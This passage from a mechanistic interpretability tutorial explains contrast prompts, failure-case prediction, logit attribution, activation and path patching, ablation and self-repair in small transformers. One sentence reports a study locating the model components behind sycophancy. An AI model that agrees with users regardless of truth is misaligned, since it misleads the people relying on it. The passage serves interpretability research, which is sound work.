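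In the Alex Hart prompt, changing "Hart" to "Carroll" changes the answer word and gives a true contrast pair. Changing the first "Alex" to "Sarah" changes the cue, so the prompt no longer has a right answer and the logit difference moves towards zero instead of changing sign. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* uses activation patching to test both changes on Nanda's two-layer GELU model. With the changed surname, the information moves from the position of "Hart" to the end of the prompt in the second layer. With the changed first name, it moves to the position of "Hart" in the first layer, then to the end in the second. These are the two steps of the induction account, and changing only the surname would have revealed only the second.

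Word order allows finer distinctions. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several corruptions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

| Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | Mary | |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether a name repeats |
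| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | Every name |

A part of the model that tracks only whether the answer is the second name would show an effect in the second row but not in the third. Which name the researcher changes can also determine which heads they find. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the repeated name, they detected one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

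An unrelated prompt is usually a poor contrast because it differs from the original in too many ways at once. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to search a 2-billion-parameter model for the parts behind sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When ordinary web or encyclopaedia text replaced the matched contrast questions, the resulting intervention had no effect on sycophancy.

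### Token counts and awkward words

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that position five in one corresponds to position five in the other. Counting words isn't enough, because the tokeniser may split a name like "Colosseum" or "Eiffel Tower" into more tokens than it has words. If the token counts differ, the simplest fix is to choose a different replacement word. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes every pair with unequal lengths from its patching experiments.

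Researchers can also keep the length fixed by adding random noise to the embedding of the key word. Zhang and Nanda advise this only when no suitable replacement exists, because the model never saw such inputs in training. On normal indirect object prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the names left this behaviour intact, with the two names exchanging roles. With noise on the repeated name, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other, which showed that the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

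A replacement of the right length can still introduce an unwanted effect. Changing "Alex" to "Barack" in the Alex Hart prompt would make the model's learned association with "Obama" compete with the surname in the text. The words "param" and "arg" caused a similar problem in the docstring study. Trying several replacements and checking the model's top predictions on each is an easy way to catch this.

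### One prompt or many

A single pair is good for exploring because the researcher can inspect and understand every attention pattern. But the result may be a fluke of the chosen words. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives cases where an automatic search on one prompt failed to find a circuit that reproduced the model's answer, while searches on paraphrases succeeded. Generating many pairs from a template averages out such accidents, and using every pair in both directions removes any fixed preference for one answer.

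A template has the opposite weakness, because all its prompts may use one mechanism out of several. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found circuits for individual prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small grouped by name order. When the answer was the second name, the head that copies it appeared to use a signal marking it as the second item of a pair, but the same head relied on different signals when the answer was the first name. The descriptions of these signals are tentative because an AI model wrote them, but a study with only one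 name order could not have found the difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

Mixing templates does not solve this. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in an 8-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 1 means matching the full model, the combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition. The search had merged two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the combined circuit's high scores. Averaging over different templates could hide the same problem. One indirect object circuit did well on average but failed on same-gender prompts.

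Some changes of wording matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction in a rating prompt changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of examples. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow variations while exploring, then a wide set of prompts to confirm the explanation. The wide set should vary everything the explanation mentions and, ideally, a few things that should make no difference. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that carried over to new subjects and verbs and to most changes to the sentence, but not to sentences with an adverb just before the verb.

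## Finding inputs where the model fails

The model answers correctly on both a minimal input and its contrast. Nanda also tells researchers to look for failure cases, which are inputs where the model should show the behaviour, according to the task description, but does not.

Early in a project, researchers use failure cases to find the limits of the behaviour. Suppose a model completes "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" with "Hart". The model may have learned that people keep their surnames, or an induction head may be copying whatever followed the earlier "Alex". Both hypotheses predict success on this prompt. If the first sentence is changed to "Her name was ALEX HART", the surname hypothesis still predicts success, but the induction hypothesis predicts failure, because "ALEX" and "Alex" are different tokens and the head has no match. If the model fails, the surname hypothesis is wrong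 or at least needs an exception, and the researcher has learned that the behaviour depends on repeated tokens.

A failure that an explanation predicted is stronger evidence for it than another success on an ordinary prompt. If the model gets 99% of ordinary prompts right, every plausible explanation predicts success on the next one, so a success does little to distinguish between them. Now suppose one explanation predicts an 80% chance that the model will fail on an unusual prompt, while its rivals predict 5%. A failure multiplies the odds in favour of that explanation by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A success multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.2, so it would be substantial evidence against the explanation.

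### Errors built into a single head

Some failures follow directly from the architecture, as with the one-layer head that cannot raise "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues compare the head to a function that splits into two factors:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

Here a is the earlier token ("keep"), b is the current token and c is the possible next token. The first factor is how strongly b attends to a, and the second is how much an attended a raises the logit of c. No term depends on b and c together. With invented values, suppose "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4, while a fully attended "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay":

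| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The second row is always a multiple of the first. To remove the 1.5 for "keep … in bay", the head would have to stop attending to "keep" from "in" or stop raising "bay". Either change would also remove one of the correct phrases.

The error may not change the model's top prediction. Adding 1.5 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so "bay" might go from 0.01% to 0.045% and still rank far below "mind". A researcher could find the error by comparing the logit of "bay" after "keep it in" and after "leave it in". A higher logit after "keep it in" would count against the hypothesis that the model stores "keep in mind" as a single phrase.

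A whole model can get around the limit of a single head. A second head could attend to "keep" only from "at", leaving the first to handle "in". The direct path from embedding to unembedding could also make "mind" less likely after "at", though it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. Elhage and colleagues expected larger models to mask these errors in part, but did not test this or measure how much the errors affected performance. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team reported significant evidence on its Transformer Circuits Thread that real language models spread attention features over several heads, so the limits of one head are a poor guide to such a model's errors.

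### Suspected errors in induction

Nanda's list of open problems includes several inputs on which he suspected the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model would fail. In one, the name "Claire" first appears as two tokens and later as one.

An induction head can also fail when the current token has appeared earlier with different tokens after it. In the text "the red car and the blue van. Later, the red car and the", the pattern continues with "blue". For a head that matches only the current token, there are three earlier positions just after "the", containing "red", "blue" and "red". If the head attends to them equally, "red" gets two thirds of the attention and "blue" one third, so the head favours the wrong word. A model that matched the last two tokens would predict "blue", because "and the" appears only once before and is followed by "blue".

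If a two-layer model gets this right, the simple two-head account is incomplete. The missing piece may be a connection in the corrected diagram from Elhage and colleagues, which showed some induction heads taking input from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The researcher could check whether the model relies on that connection here.

Nanda also suggested looking at tokens that often end a repeated passage, such as a full stop, an exclamation mark or a closing quotation mark. If "Anna" followed "See you soon!" the first time, an induction head will raise the probability of "Anna" after the second "See you soon!", even though the repetition has probably ended. There may be no single correct next token, so the error would be giving "Anna" too much probability.

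He suggested that a third attention layer, or MLP layers, might fix these. He also warned researchers to check that the two-layer model fails before looking for the mechanism that lets a deeper model succeed.

### Prompts that fool the indirect object circuit

The best-known attempt to predict failures from a circuit used the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's behaviour on this task with 26 of its 144 attention heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record where the earlier copy was. Some induction heads provide the same information through a different mechanism. At the last position, inhibition heads read this information and change the queries of the name mover heads, so that those heads attend less to "John". They then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it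 to the output. In effect, the circuit finds all the names, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains.

This algorithm has no name left to output if "Mary" is repeated as well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two names and the part to be completed. The extra sentence might cause errors for some other reason, so they also ran a control in which that sentence repeated "John" instead.

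| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. But if the model removed every repeated name, it would have to guess between the two names and would be wrong about half the time. It was wrong less than a quarter of the time, so the algorithm predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the model does on them.

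In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined this gap. They wrote 200 prompts in which "Mary" appears twice and 200 in which it appears three times. They ran the full model, then the circuit alone, with everything outside it replaced by average values. The table gives mean logit differences.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
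|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With two appearances, the full model's logit difference corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the right name, or 89%. With three, the model still favoured the right name on average. More surprisingly, the circuit alone did better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's algorithm cannot solve.

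This happened because of how the circuit was tested. The original circuit includes connections into the duplicate-detecting heads from the second "John" but not from a second "Mary", because ordinary prompts have no second "Mary". With everything else replaced by averages, the circuit could not detect that "Mary" had been repeated, so it suppressed "John" every time. In the full model, one of the inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Testing these prompts only on the isolated circuit would have badly misled a researcher about the model.

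Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with ten more connections for each extra "Mary". These circuits did worse than the full model, but their performance declined with the model's, which the original circuit's had not. The original account was therefore largely right about the heads but incomplete about their inputs. On these prompts, the model also did better when "Mary" came before "John", perhaps partly because an early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

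### A wrong heuristic, or a small model?

An English speaker chooses "Mary" because John is doing the giving and people don't usually give drinks to themselves. The right rule is therefore to exclude the subject of the last clause, however often each name has appeared. GPT-2 small instead relies on excluding the repeated name, which is wrong by the standard of the task description. Both rules give the same answer on ordinary prompts, so the difference shows only on altered ones.

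Limited capacity explains the errors of the one-layer models well, because a single head cannot avoid them. Elhage and colleagues think the head is probably still useful to the model on balance. It makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but wastes some probability on "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", which almost nobody writes. Limited capacity explains the errors of GPT-2 small less well. Nothing about a twelve-layer model prevents it from finding the subject of a clause, and two of the inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John" even when "Mary" is repeated too. A better explanation is that training rewards good average predictions, and text where the two rules give different predictions may be too rare for the model to learn the better rule.

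Running the altered prompts on larger models would show whether the errors disappear with size, but not why. A larger model might have learned the right rule, or it might have a bigger collection of imperfect rules that rarely all fail together. To tell these apart, the researcher would need new prompts on which other likely shortcuts, such as choosing the name that came first, give the wrong answer.

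### Two failures predicted from a list-counting circuit

A more precise prediction comes from the OpenAI team that wrote the twenty Python tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In one task, the model has to end a list of numbers with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is inside another list. Each option is a single token. The circuit works in three steps:

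1. **Detect opening brackets.** The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in its vector). An attention head in layer 2 combines these into a signal that is strong at opening brackets.
2. **Average over the context.** The head's queries are close to zero and its keys are the same everywhere, so all positions get the same score and the softmax gives them equal weight. The head's output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over all the tokens so far. It writes this average to another channel, which serves as the model's measure of depth.
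3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. The tokens compete for its attention with a fixed score called an attention sink, which wins when the depth is low. When the depth is high enough, the tokens win and the head raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

If the bracket signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the depth after n tokens, k of them opening brackets, is k/n. The model should predict two closing brackets when k/n is above some threshold. In the invented examples below, the threshold is 0.06 and the nested list has one inner list.

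| Input | Opening brackets (k) | Tokens (n) | Depth (k/n) | Predicted closing brackets | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.080 | Two | One |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | Two | Two |
| Still longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | One | Two |

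The third row gives the first predicted failure. Python ignores comments, so an unmatched opening bracket in a comment doesn't change how the list should end. The averaging head still counts the bracket, so the flat list looks nested.

The last row shows the second kind of failure, which Gao and colleagues call context dilution. Every number added to the list increases n without increasing k, so the depth falls in proportion to 1/n. With these figures, it drops below the threshold once the text is longer than 2/0.06, or about 33 tokens. At 40 tokens the nested list has the same depth as the flat list at 20, so the later head cannot distinguish them.

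Both predictions were correct. An adversarial comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it predict only one. The dilution errors occurred in the complete model as well as in the extracted circuit, and they tracked the strength of the depth channel. Gao and colleagues had simplified the circuit by hand, removing some parts that looked redundant, including a layer 3 contribution that amplifies the depth signal, and rescaling two activations to compensate. An error found only in the simplified circuit might have come from those changes.

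This is also a stricter test than the one with repeated names. The indirect object algorithm predicted that the model would do worse on certain prompts, while the averaging account predicts how the internal signal should decline with length, and a smooth curve is harder to match by luck than a drop in accuracy. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes its more complicated circuits in general as harder to explain completely, but says that partial explanations can still predict what a model does.

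Dilution also caused errors in dense models (ordinary models without the restriction on weights) of similar capability, so the problem is not peculiar to sparse training. This suggests that dense models might average brackets too, but any mechanism that loses information about an opening bracket over a long stretch of text would fail on the same inputs. To find out, researchers would need to look for the averaging step inside a dense model.

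### Other causes of a failure

A failure can come from a part of the model unrelated to the circuit under study. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect object prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects. They counted an answer as right only if the model's first word was the correct name, so their overall accuracy of 80% is not comparable with the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, who checked whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

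Moghadasi and Ghaderi then searched for internal features that were more active when the model failed. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the residual stream as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed prompts. But when they removed it, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which suggests that the idea of encryption keys was not what interfered with the choice of name. On four other random sets of prompts, "the keys" still caused most attempts to fail, but the feature most strongly associated with failure was different each time. The cause could still be several features together, or something in an earlier layer.

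The model may simply have written "the", as in "the keys to the car". The scoring would count this as a failure even if the circuit had correctly ranked Mary above John. The logit difference between the two names would help to test this. If it stayed high on the "keys" prompts, the model would still be favouring the right name, and the failure would come from whatever made it predict something other than a name.

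Inputs far from the training data cause a similar problem. A model may do badly on a very long list or a strange comment just because its training data contained few of them, and such a failure is not evidence for the proposed mechanism. The best protection is a control input that is just as unusual but on which the mechanism predicts success, like the extra sentence that repeated "John". For the stray bracket, the control could be the same comment with the bracket replaced by another symbol.

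Dilution allows an even better control. In the example above, the nested list fails at 40 tokens because its depth is 2/40, or 0.05. If a stray opening bracket replaces a token in an earlier comment, the depth rises to 3/40, or 0.075, back above the threshold. The averaging account predicts that the stray bracket, which causes a wrong answer on a flat list, will correct the answer on a long nested one. If unfamiliar text were the whole problem, making the input stranger should not help.

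## Working backwards from the output to the parts that cause it

Testing prompts can show that a model copies a surname, but not which of its attention heads does the copying. To find out, researchers usually start at the model's answer and work back towards the input, checking at each step which earlier parts supplied the information that a later part used.

### Splitting the logit difference

A logit difference splits among the parts of a model in the same way as a single logit. Write the final residual stream vector as r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one term for each part. Let u(a) and u(b) be the unembedding vectors of the right answer and a chosen wrong one, and let s be the number that the last layer normalisation divides by. Leaving out constant bias terms:

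logit(a) − logit(b) = (u(a) − u(b)) · r / s = Σᵢ (u(a) − u(b)) · cᵢ / s

Each term of the last sum is one part's direct contribution to the logit difference, and calculating all of them is called direct logit attribution. The invented figures below are for a two-layer attention-only model completing "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", with "Carroll" as the wrong answer.

| Part | Adds to "Hart" | Adds to "Carroll" | Difference |
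|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Alex" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All first-layer heads | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Second-layer head A | 6.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Second-layer head B | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Other second-layer heads | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 11.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Head A accounts for most of the difference. Head B raises both surnames about equally, so its effect nearly cancels.

The sum is exact only for a fixed s. Removing one part changes s, which rescales all the other contributions. Suppose s is 2 and removing head A's output reduces it to 1.6. The other contributions, which added up to 0.7, now add up to 0.7 × 2/1.6, or about 0.9. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit difference by 4.6 instead of 4.8.

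That error is small, but it can be much larger. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in ordinary text. The average error in direct logit attribution was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. The error vanished in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, but that is a slightly different model.

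A formula from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, helps to explain why the error can be so large. If L is the original logit and s′ is the new divisor after a last-layer head's output has changed, then:

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × L + (s/s′) × change in the head's direct contribution

The first term depends on the whole logit, no matter how small the head's own contribution is. If s/s′ is 1.02, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3, which is enough to hide the effect of removing a head with a modest contribution. The same formula applies to a logit difference, but a difference of 3 would rise by only 0.06, which is another reason to work with logit differences.

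Direct logit attribution suits late layers because it leaves out whatever later parts do with an output. In an attention-only model, a last-layer head's output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding, so the head has only a direct effect. An early head, such as the previous token head, may contribute almost nothing directly, even though it lets head A find "Hart". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared each layer's direct contribution with the effect of replacing its output in a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that the two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers.

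### Contributions that later heads erase

Direct logit attribution also assumes that whatever a part writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues suspected this was sometimes false. A model has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions, and they saw hints that some parts free up space by writing the negative of what an earlier part wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in Nanda's four-layer GELU model. To measure how much of a head's output b was still present in a later stream vector a, they calculated a projection ratio:

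projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the first head's output. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the input the six heads used to compute their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. This shows that most of the removal depended on the six heads reading that output.

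Direct logit attribution can overstate a head's effect when later heads erase its output. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than for "top", and attribution suggested that the first-layer head contributed to the difference. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with 300 samples of unrelated text, and its apparent contribution hardly changed, because its output happened to point towards "bottom" whatever the text was about. In ordinary text, the six later heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution on average. A researcher using attribution alone might mistakenly conclude that the first-layer head produces the answer "bottom" and that the later heads work against it.

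Testing a head on prompts with different right answers helps to catch this. If the head favours "bottom" just as much when the answer is "top", it is not choosing between them. Janiak and colleagues also recommend activation patching, which takes into account everything that happens after the head.

### Copying activations between two prompts

In *how to think about activation patching*, Nanda describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Most of them do the same thing on both prompts of a contrast pair, and activation patching locates the parts that carry the difference:

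1. Run the clean prompt, save its internal values and record the logit difference.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its logit difference, using the same two answers.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's output at one position with the value saved from the clean run. Let the model recompute everything that comes later.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat for the next part or position.

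Researchers usually rescale the result, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In the Eiffel Tower example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" was 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the one about the Colosseum, a gap of 4. A patch that raises the difference from −1 to 2 closes 3/4 of that gap, so its score is 0.75. The score is negative if the patch lowers the difference below −1, and greater than 1 if it raises the difference above 3.

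The researcher can also patch in the other direction by copying a corrupted value into the clean run. The score is then the fraction of the clean behaviour lost, which is (LD clean − LD patched) divided by the same denominator. If the patch lowers LD from 3 to 0, the score is also 0.75.

Each score needs its own run, so testing 16 heads at 12 positions takes 192 runs. That is easy for a toy model, but for larger models researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to smaller parts once it is clear where the information travels.

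*How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* did this for the Alex Hart prompt by patching each head of the two-layer GELU model separately, after finding the two steps in the residual stream. Changing the surname affected the output mainly through head 1.6 at the end of the prompt. (Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so this head is in the second layer.) Head 0.2 mattered at the position of "Hart", but only when the first "Alex" changed, as expected of a previous token head. Head 0.1 mattered at the end when either "Alex" changed, which suggested that it detects repeated tokens. The attention patterns supported all three interpretations, with head 1.6 attending to the surname.

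Head 0.1 is not part of the standard induction account. It may provide a second route by recording where the earlier "Alex" was so that head 1.6 can find the surname by position. The tutorial did not test this, and its author could not tell what a weaker head, 1.1, was doing.

### AND and OR circuits

The two directions of patching can give opposite results for the same part. Suppose parts A and B both feed into part C, and the logit difference is 3 when C is on and −1 when it is off. A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The table shows the logit difference after patching A alone.

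| How C depends on A and B | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | −1 (0% restored) | −1 (100% lost) |
| OR: C needs either one | 3 (100% restored) | 3 (0% lost) |
| Sum: each turns C half on | 1 (50% restored) | 1 (50% lost) |

In the AND circuit, patching clean A into the corrupted run has no effect because B is still off, so A's role shows up only when corrupted A is patched into the clean run, which is enough to break it. The OR circuit needs the opposite direction, from clean to corrupted, because the clean run still works with corrupted A as long as B is on. Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C has the full effect in every case.

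AND circuits are common because a chain of heads often works like one. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, copying clean values into them identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to produce "Prize" because that value already reflects both words, but restoring the head's output has no effect without "Peace". A high score from copying in this direction may therefore identify only the last component in a chain.

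OR circuits occur where heads duplicate each other's work. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for important connections twice, once by corrupting the clean run and once by restoring the corrupted run. They classed connections found only by corrupting as AND, those found only by restoring as OR, and those found by both as sums. In the indirect object task, OR connections into a given part came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and AND connections usually came from heads with different functions, as one would expect if OR heads are spares and AND heads perform separate steps. However, the classification depends on the threshold for keeping a connection. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some sums will look like ANDs or ORs, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number from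 each.

### Tracing queries, keys and values

Direct logit attribution finds the heads that write the answer, and their attention patterns show which positions they copy from. An earlier part of the model can affect one of these heads by changing the head's queries, keys or values.

Ordinary patching does not separate these routes. It also cannot tell whether A affects the output through B, or affects it directly while B merely adjusts the strength of the effect. Path patching can, because it changes only what one part sends to another. To test whether head h affects the query of head k, the researcher would:

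1. Run the original prompt with h's output taken from another prompt and every other head's output held at its original value, and save the query that k would receive.
2. Run the original prompt again with nothing changed except k's query, which is replaced by the saved one.
3. Let everything after k recompute, and measure the logit difference.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops this into a general way of stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

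Wang and colleagues used path patching to build their indirect object circuit from the output backwards. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps were:

| What the patch affects | Heads found | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| The logits | Three name mover heads | "Mary" |
| Queries of the name mover heads | Four inhibition heads | The second "John" |
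| Values of the inhibition heads | Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads | The first "John", or the token after it |
| Keys of the induction heads | Two previous token heads | The previous token |

At each step, Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads did. To check that the name mover heads copy names, they took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer, applied a head's OV circuit and converted the result into logits. For the name mover heads, the original name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

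The researchers next traced the name mover heads' queries, rather than their keys or values. The values seemed to be simple copies of the names, and the keys for "Mary" probably contained little about the task, since "Mary" comes before "John" is repeated. When the researchers patched the four inhibition heads' effect on the queries, the name mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

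In the first step, Wang and colleagues also found the two heads that lower the logit of "Mary". They speculate that these negative heads limit the loss when the model is wrong. The heads make a circuit harder to evaluate, because a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model without being a better explanation.

### When the weights can be read directly

All the experiments above depend on the chosen prompts. In a small attention-only model, the researcher can sometimes avoid this dependence by multiplying weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that holding the attention patterns fixed and treating layer normalisation as a fixed scale makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. The model's output then splits into paths from a token to the logits, and each path is a product of matrices.

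The same approach shows whether one head can affect another. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, Elhage and colleagues measure K-composition as:

‖QK₂ · OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

Here QK₂ and OV₁ are the heads' combined matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The researchers subtract the score expected for random matrices. A high score means that head 1 writes in directions that head 2's keys are sensitive to, but this may not matter on a particular prompt. The software bug affected the published diagram of these scores.

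Paths can also run through the OV circuits of two heads in turn, with the second head copying what the first one moved. Elhage and colleagues removed these paths from a two-layer model and found little effect on its loss. They could therefore focus on single heads and on how first-layer heads change second-layer attention.

Analysing the weights directly works much less well once a model has MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. A path through an MLP's non-linear function can't be reduced to one fixed matrix. Researchers can still use the weights to check a specific claim, such as whether a head copies names in general, after they have used patching to find which head to examine.

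### What to put in place of an output

Ablation replaces a part's output to find out what the model does without it. The choice of replacement affects what the model loses. Suppose a head's output supports names in general by 4 on every prompt, and also favours "Mary" over "John" by 1 when "Mary" is right and by −1 when "John" is right. On a prompt where "Mary" is right:

| Replacement | Support for names in general | "Mary" minus "John" |
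|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over balanced prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Value from a prompt where "John" is right | 4 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes everything a part outputs, including any constant that later parts may rely on. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps whatever is the same across those prompts and removes what varies. They averaged over prompts with three different names, because every ordinary indirect object prompt repeats a name and the average would preserve that information. They averaged over one template at a time so that each position kept its grammatical role.

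Resample ablation replaces a part's value with the value it has on another input. If that input is a matched contrast prompt, this is the same as copying a corrupted value into the clean run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates the backward search, uses resample ablation instead of zeros or means because those might be vectors that the part would never produce. The docstring study also used values from other inputs, and causal scrubbing extends the idea to a whole explanation. The combination of old and new values can still be one that no real prompt would produce. The results also depend on which input supplies the replacement. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the results varied a lot between them.

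Zero ablation also tends to disturb layer normalisation more than mean or resample ablation does. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens to which it had contributed most. The divisor in the final layer normalisation fell on all of these tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation. A smaller divisor increases the remaining logits. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding layer normalisation fixed, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation.

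### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the search for heads that directly affect the logits and selected eight that now contributed much of the logit difference. Four of these backup heads had behaved much like name mover heads before the ablation. The other four varied, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

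An ablation can therefore badly understate what a head normally does. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Self-repair can happen without a backup head. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Removing a head can also shrink the divisor in layer normalisation, which similarly offsets some of the drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of self-repair.

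Why models have backup heads is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that stops the others. In support of this, some backup heads copy names in ordinary text. Previous token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, though Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

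Self-repair is usually incomplete, so important heads still tend to stand out in a search. Backup heads are harder to find because they may do very little in the clean run, and copying their output into a corrupted run may then restore nothing. The most reliable way to find them is to disable the main heads first and then repeat the search, as Wang and colleagues did. This can be worth doing when a head makes a large direct contribution but ablating it has almost no effect. Such a head may have a backup, or a later part may be erasing its output.

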